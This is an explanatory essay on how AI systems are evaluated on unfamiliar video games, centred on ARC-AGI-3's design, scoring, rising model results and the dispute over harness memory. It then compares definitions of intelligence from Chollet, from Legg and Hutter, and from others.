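The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median, measured as a geometric mean across the games. On 30 to 40 percent of the games, the models scored less than 1 percent of the human median, and on most of the others they scored between 10 and 30 percent. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, a model that scored 1 percent of the human median on 35 games and 25 percent on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8 percent, but an ordinary average of about 17 percent.

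All seven models date from 2025. Their successors do much better on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, so the AI GameStore scores probably understate what current models can do.

Training on generated games also seems to help. For Game2Player, Luo and colleagues adapted web games into 568 training environments and collected 307 hours of AI models playing them. Training on that material raised a 9-billion-weight model's average progress on GameWorld, a separate set of 34 browser games, from 30.0 to 53.1 percent. One human novice reached 64.1 percent.

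Most of these tests pause the game while the model thinks, which hides how much worse models play in real time. In another experiment that Luo and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra passed 75 percent of 100 generated minigames when the games paused and 9 percent when they kept running. When the models could write code, they wrote programs to play for them, so they didn't have to react in real time. Small networks trained on recorded play lose much less when the game keeps running. On four other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games no longer paused. A network with 8 billion weights, trained on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, fell by only 4.4 points and scored higher, at 29.5.

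## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which players must find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. Agents tested on other unseen games usually got some help, such as a list of controls or a written instruction. The score depends on how few actions players need, because the foundation's co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. At the launch in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1 percent. In November, one model scored 100 percent with one test setup and 70.3 percent with another.

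### The games

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo the last action, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

The designers assumed only that players understand basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose. They left out words, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction. In one game, ls20, a player acting at random completes it about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine the mechanics the player has met so far.

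To keep the games distinct, the designers used the rule of thumb that two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games over the internet, so there is a small risk that they leak. It keeps the fully private games for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so they are a stricter test than Procgen's held-out levels.

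A high score on the public games is therefore weak evidence of general ability. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying recorded human play, much as the Brute repeated its best sequences of actions in Atari games.

### The human baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They were given no instructions and only one attempt per game, though they could restart a level. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

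A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people completed every level, and developers reworked the games that failed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game had at least two solvers, not that a typical person can solve them all.

For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the larger of the two middle values if an even number finished. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100 percent means matching a typical successful player on every level of every game. Few individuals would reach that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

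The difference between one person and a group was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first benchmark of static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the benchmark's private test scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every task.

### How the score works

The foundation calls its measure relative human action efficiency. If people needed h actions to finish a level and the agent needed a, then

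level score = (h / a)²

A level that the agent does not finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on:

game score = Σ (weight × level score) / Σ weight

Take an invented game with three levels. People needed 10 actions for the first level and 20 for the second. The agent finishes each of them in 20 actions and never finishes the third. It scores (10/20)² = 0.25 on the first level and (20/20)² = 1 on the second, so

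game score = (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 37.5%

Without the squaring, the agent would score 0.5 on the first level and 41.7 percent on the game. Most of the lost score comes from the unfinished level, which is worth half the total.

An agent that plays better than people earns a small bonus, which can raise its score on a level to as much as 115 percent, according to the paper's text. (The printed formula would allow 132 percent, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring.) Another rule prevents the bonus from making up for unfinished levels. In the invented game, an agent that earned 115 percent on only the first two levels would otherwise score 57.5 percent, but the rule limits it to 3/6, or 50 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

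To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person. This hardly affects the score, since finishing the level at that point would earn only about 4 percent.

The measure counts only actions taken in the game. An agent that simulates a million moves before making ten gets the same score as one that makes the ten immediately. The score therefore reflects how much experience of a game an agent needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. Older agents were very inefficient by this standard. DQN, for example, trained on ten million frames of each Atari game.

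### From 12.58 percent to 100 percent

The foundation held a preview competition in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones for the final test. The winning agent, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, was a small convolutional network. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves on those that did nothing. It scored 12.58 percent on the hidden games and completed 18 levels. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had visited and scored 6.71 percent. Both agents tried as many promising actions as they could and relied on chance to find a winning combination.

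Large general-purpose models scored lower on the full benchmark than StochasticGoose had on the preview games. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 0.10 percent. The comparison with StochasticGoose is loose, because three preview games are a small sample and its developers built it for this kind of game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores on the same set for the next OpenAI and Anthropic models, with 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

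Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results for two setups, which differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves its private reasoning and summarizes long histories.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
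| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which states that they cover the semi-private games. The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. These should also be semi-private scores, because the foundation's policy is to keep public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

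ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry without stating which setup was used. GPT-5.6's score of 7.78 percent in July comes from the standard setup, while GPT-6's 99.95 percent in September evidently comes from the adapter. On the standard setup, the gain over those eight weeks was about 55 points, compared with the 92-point difference between the listed scores.

The same list shows that many other recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of static puzzles, and 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 61.4 and 10.05 percent. Models that can find the rule behind a few worked examples evidently still struggle when they also have to choose what to try and work out the goal.

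### The dispute over memory

OpenAI started the argument about setups in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored low. Such models reason privately before they reply. The company found that the benchmark's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

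OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's private reasoning and summarizing old history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The foundation replied that its official scores use one standard method, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further disagreement over whether the foundation had accessed the model through an older interface that lacked some features.

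In September the foundation began publishing both kinds of score. The argument continued because OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the company for declaring the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on a score of 99.9 percent when the same model scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's own software.

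The foundation's full results for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory matters. Each row is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest without it. With the standard harness, a little reasoning was worse than none. A plausible explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries over to the next turn. Private reasoning is lost unless the model copies it into its notes. The foundation did not test this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's account.

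The adapter is the fairer choice for comparing models with people, because neither of OpenAI's two settings contains any information about the games, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is useful for comparing models with each other because they all get the same interface, although it favours models that keep good notes. The adapter doesn't account for most of the progress, since the best score on the standard setup alone rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in eight months.

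### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. When these models score low, it is therefore mainly because they never worked out some of the games, not because they wasted actions.

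People might use fewer actions if they had a stronger incentive to. They earned a bonus for solving a game, regardless of how many moves they took, and the short sessions encouraged them to hurry. Some did restart a level to finish it in fewer moves. But a person can press a key to see what happens with almost no effort, while a model may do a lot of reasoning before each move.

Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its reasoning was expensive. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus when they succeeded.

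### Writing the rules as a program

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, one of the strongest agents on the public games in July 2026. Schema has a language model write the game's rules as a computer program rather than rely on notes. The model first decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how each action will change those objects, and runs the code on the record of play so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. It can then try out plans inside the program without using any actions in the real game.

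Suppose a blue square has moved one cell to the right every time the agent pressed a certain key, so the program's rule is "this key adds 1 to the square's column". On the next press, the square is next to a grey cell and doesn't move. The model adds "unless the next cell is grey" to the rule and checks that it still fits all the earlier moves. Once the rules seem reliable, an ordinary search program can look for a route to the suspected goal. If the route fails in the real game, the rules have to fit that result too.

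In Breakout, the Schema Network received a correct label for every pixel, and Lehmann's language models received each game's source code. Schema's language model has to work out both the objects and the rules from a grid of numbers.

GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games in three different setups, which gives a rough idea of what each addition contributes.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
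|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Private reasoning kept, history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the higher of the two scores. They used the same rule for their best result, about 99 percent, which combined Claude Opus 4.8 with reruns by Claude Fable 5. But rerunning the weaker games is unlikely to explain a gain of 57 points. Schema changes several things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the program, the checking or the planning.

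A more serious concern is that anyone who designs a harness can study the public games. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they could see only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, TR87, but on another, BP35, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The harness builders had in effect overfitted to certain kinds of game, although the model's weights never changed. The foundation therefore keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard and lists them on a separate one.

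The foundation's competition is a better test of such methods because it uses the fully private games and the winning programs must run without an internet connection. Tufa Labs, whose small network had won the preview, took the first mid-season prize in 2026 with an agent called The Duck. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a small open-source language model that treats each game as a coding problem and plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56 percent. That is well below the best scores on the public games, but it shows that purpose-built agents can handle many games their designers have never seen.

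Models also write rules down without a harness for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving the coloured parts of a mechanism in order. When the foundation let Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote a small library for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

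### What changed since the pixel-trained agents

The Atari and Procgen agents started from random weights and learned everything from one game's rewards. Their training did not reward forming a concept of a wall or a guard that would apply to another game. A large pretrained model has already learned such concepts from text, images and code. After two moves, it can infer that the grey cells are probably walls and plan an experiment to check.

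*ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though developers had pretrained them on ever more data. Scores on that benchmark rose once models could reason at length about each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 requires reasoning over many moves, which helps explain why memory and code helped so much. AdA, the XLand agent, also adapted by remembering its earlier attempts, but only within the one world it had trained in.

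Perception is also easier for the new agents because they receive each screen as text, with a number for the colour of every cell. They don't have to interpret camera images or recognize unfamiliar artwork, but they still have to work out which cells belong together. On TR87, Opus 4.6 went from failure to near-perfect play with the same kind of input. This suggests that the text format did not cause the failure, though one game is weak evidence for all 135.

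Scores may also have risen because the models had practised on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct colours in ARC puzzles. The paper warns that a company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions.

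The private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to prepare for, because their mechanics differ from those of the public games. But the format has been public since the 2025 preview, and a company could generate thousands of games in that format. A model trained on them would resemble the XLand agents, which did well on new tasks built from familiar parts. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the improvement came from such practice and how much from better general reasoning.

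ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress towards generalization but does not consider the model an AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside games. The games also wait for the player to act, and the same model did far worse on generated minigames that kept running while it chose its next move.

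## Two readings of superhuman play: skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

GPT-6 Astra finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than people took. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Both results are superhuman, but the first measures how quickly a system learned an unfamiliar game, and the second measures how well a system played after training. Researchers disagree about which is better evidence of intelligence.

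### Buying skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues for measuring intelligence by learning speed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same reasoning does not work for a machine. Its developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's term, by building in the knowledge it needs, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or by giving it unlimited practice.

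His extreme example is a lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well, because a computer can generate as many situations as the table needs. More entries would raise the score, but the table would get no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

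Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. He did not regard CoinRun's held-out levels as strong evidence against this, because they come from the same generator as the training levels and developers can produce as many levels as they like. He also called OpenAI Five brittle because members of the public found ways to beat it within days. That description is a little too strong, since very few teams beat it.

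He accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, someone who only wants a chess program should judge it by how well it plays.

### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet defines a learner's intelligence as the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities depend on the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of those bits that the learner's starting state supplies. Experience is the share that the training data supplies, added up step by step. If a slow learner has to see the same fact ten times, all ten count, so its experience can exceed 1, but repeats do not count for a learner that understood the first time.

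Generalization difficulty is the share of the test solution that is still missing given the learner's starting state and the shortest program that plays perfectly in training. In ordinary CoinRun, a program that avoids obstacles and goes right works on both the training levels and new levels from the same generator, so the difficulty is zero. If the test levels put the coin somewhere else, the program also needs code for finding it, and the difficulty rises. A learner therefore gets no credit for passing a test that the shortest training solution would also pass.

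The table compares three invented systems with the same score on the same game.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three would tie on a leaderboard. By Chollet's measure, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skill, the fast learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one, and the finished program has no intelligence.

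Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real game, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison. Researchers should choose tasks that both systems can learn, set a skill level that both can reach, make sure both start with similar knowledge, and see which needs less experience to get there.

ARC-AGI-3 partly follows this advice by counting actions and limiting its games to basic concepts. But it cannot give people and models the same starting knowledge. Anything a language model learned in pretraining that helps with a game counts as priors in Chollet's formula. Astra's low action count shows that it needs little experience of a new game, but not that it would beat people on Chollet's full measure.

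Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

### Performance in many environments

The main alternative defines intelligence by what an agent can do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call it the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as

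intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ with a limited total reward that a computer can describe. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

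Legg and Hutter also give little weight to a superhuman score in one game. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the basic agent can learn something in many environments and Deep Blue only plays chess. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

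Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether intelligence should be judged by the resources an agent uses. Many definitions of intelligence mention limited resources, which Legg and Hutter consider "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure does favour fast learning, because an agent misses rewards while it is learning. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for prior knowledge or practice.

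This view makes sense for anyone who wants to use an agent. Developers pay for training once and can then copy the network at almost no cost, so 45,000 years of simulated practice is an engineering expense. Better algorithms or cheaper computers may reduce that expense, but the trained agent can do the same things however much its training cost.

The two definitions also cover different tasks. Chollet ties his to tasks that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer can describe, and suspect people might not score especially well.

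That breadth makes their measure impractical. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that it cannot evaluate real agents directly. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the basic idea of tying intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions in many environments.

### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent learning to maximize a single reward in a complex enough environment will develop most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, because it will need them to obtain the reward. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to use tools, persuade people to help and learn how tides move pebbles.

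Their main example is AlphaZero. Its only reward in Go came at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It still learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method produced different abilities in chess and shogi.

The failures of Atari and CoinRun agents do not refute this hypothesis. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to acquire the abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment, and in ordinary CoinRun the agent never had to look for the coin. They also have in mind an agent that keeps learning as it meets new situations, whereas a zero-shot test freezes the network. The XLand results fit their view fairly well, since agents trained in that more varied world handled many new tasks and often failed at things they had never had to do there.

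But the hypothesis is hard to test, because its supporters can always blame a failure on an environment that was not rich enough. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim almost meaninglessly vague and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. AlphaZero's results are specific evidence, but they cover only board games with fixed rules.

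Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need. They consider this an important problem for designers of learning algorithms. Chollet would consider an agent less intelligent if it needed enormous amounts of experience, however well it eventually played.

### Two hours of Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known comparison of how quickly humans and machines learn games. It uses Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The professional player who provided the human reference score had practised for about two hours. DQN trained for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, but scored less than 10 percent of the player's score.

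Improved versions of DQN soon followed and reached 83 and 96 percent of the human score, but they too learned slowly. The one that reached 83 percent was below 3.5 percent after two hours, hardly better than random play, and at 19 percent after 116 hours.

Two of the paper's authors also tried the game after watching an expert on video for two minutes. They scored 7,810 and 6,710 points within 20 minutes of practice, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. Comparing single-game scores with an average overstates their skill, but they had clearly learned the game quickly.

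Agents have since passed the human reference score in Frostbite, closing the gap in skill. Lake and colleagues also argue that DQN is less flexible than a person. Someone who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, collect as many fish as possible, or beat a friend by just a few points, while DQN would need substantial retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that comparing people with DQN was unfair because people bring years of experience to the game and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. They thought machines should not have to learn a game from nothing, because people never do.

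### The same game in disguise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that earlier knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, but didn't tell players the goal. They then made versions that looked or worked differently but had the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

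| Change | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders become plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangers look attractive, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| As well as misleading empty space, no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
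| Plain objects are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 minutes |

General knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, mattered more than recognizing a key or a ladder. Without any of the visual clues, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers raised the pay. Some players said they could finish only by memorizing the level.

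The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one. The agent needed about 4 million actions whether or not familiar objects were recognizable. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal artwork and 6,500 when those objects were disguised. The agent did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks are built to treat matching patterns in the same way.

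This supports Chollet's case by showing why a final score is not enough. One player can finish a game by using knowledge that applies to many games and another by trial and error, but only the first is likely to learn the next game quickly. It also weakens the usual comparison between people and machines, because part of the human advantage is prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula counts against the learner.

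Knowledge does not explain the whole difference, though. Even in the disguised version of the small game, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. But the players still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, so the experiment cannot show how fast they would learn with no relevant knowledge.

People who care mainly about skill can also use these results. It seems odd to penalize a machine for its training when we don't think less of a good player for having spent a childhood learning about objects. If such knowledge helps people learn quickly, developers can try to give machines similar knowledge through pretraining. Knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the hidden rewards. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

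Chollet's organization still holds, in *ARC-AGI-3*, that AI reasoning is limited by how well a model's training covers a subject, while human reasoning is not. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that this contrast is too sharp, since their human players became 11 times slower when the screen no longer matched what they knew. *ARC Prize 2025* argued in January 2026 that raising accuracy on the organization's static puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, but that improving efficiency still required new scientific ideas. Astra has since become efficient in the number of actions it takes, but not in the amount of computation it uses.

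### Three claims behind one score

Much of the disagreement about superhuman agents comes from conflating different claims. Blüml and colleagues distinguish the claim that an algorithm can learn many tasks from the claim that a trained agent can handle variations of its task. A third, more modest claim is that an agent has mastered a single game.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent has mastered this game | High scores against strong players in the full game, including new levels and opponents who have time to look for weaknesses |
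| The learning method works for many games | New agents trained with the same settings on games that the developers did not use for tuning, with the amount of training reported |
| The trained agent can cope with new games | Tests of the same agent on changed or unseen games, compared with people who get the same information and practice |

A superhuman score is evidence of mastery only under the conditions of the test. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents but lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

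DQN and AlphaZero are good evidence that one learning method can work for many games, but not that a trained agent can cope with new ones, because both methods produced a separate network for each game. DQN's networks often failed when the game they were trained on changed slightly. Both definitions of intelligence are consistent with these results. In Chollet's terms, any intelligence belongs to the process that produces the network, and the frozen network is only its product. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the learning algorithm and the frozen network would be two different agents with separate ratings.

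Blüml and colleagues make only the claim about trained agents. In a footnote, they limit "intelligence" in their title to the ability to adapt to task simplifications that people handle easily.

Which claim matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a strong Go opponent only needs an agent that has mastered Go, while a developer choosing an algorithm for a new game needs one that learns well and efficiently. If an agent has to act in situations its developers did not foresee, they need evidence that the trained agent itself can handle such situations.
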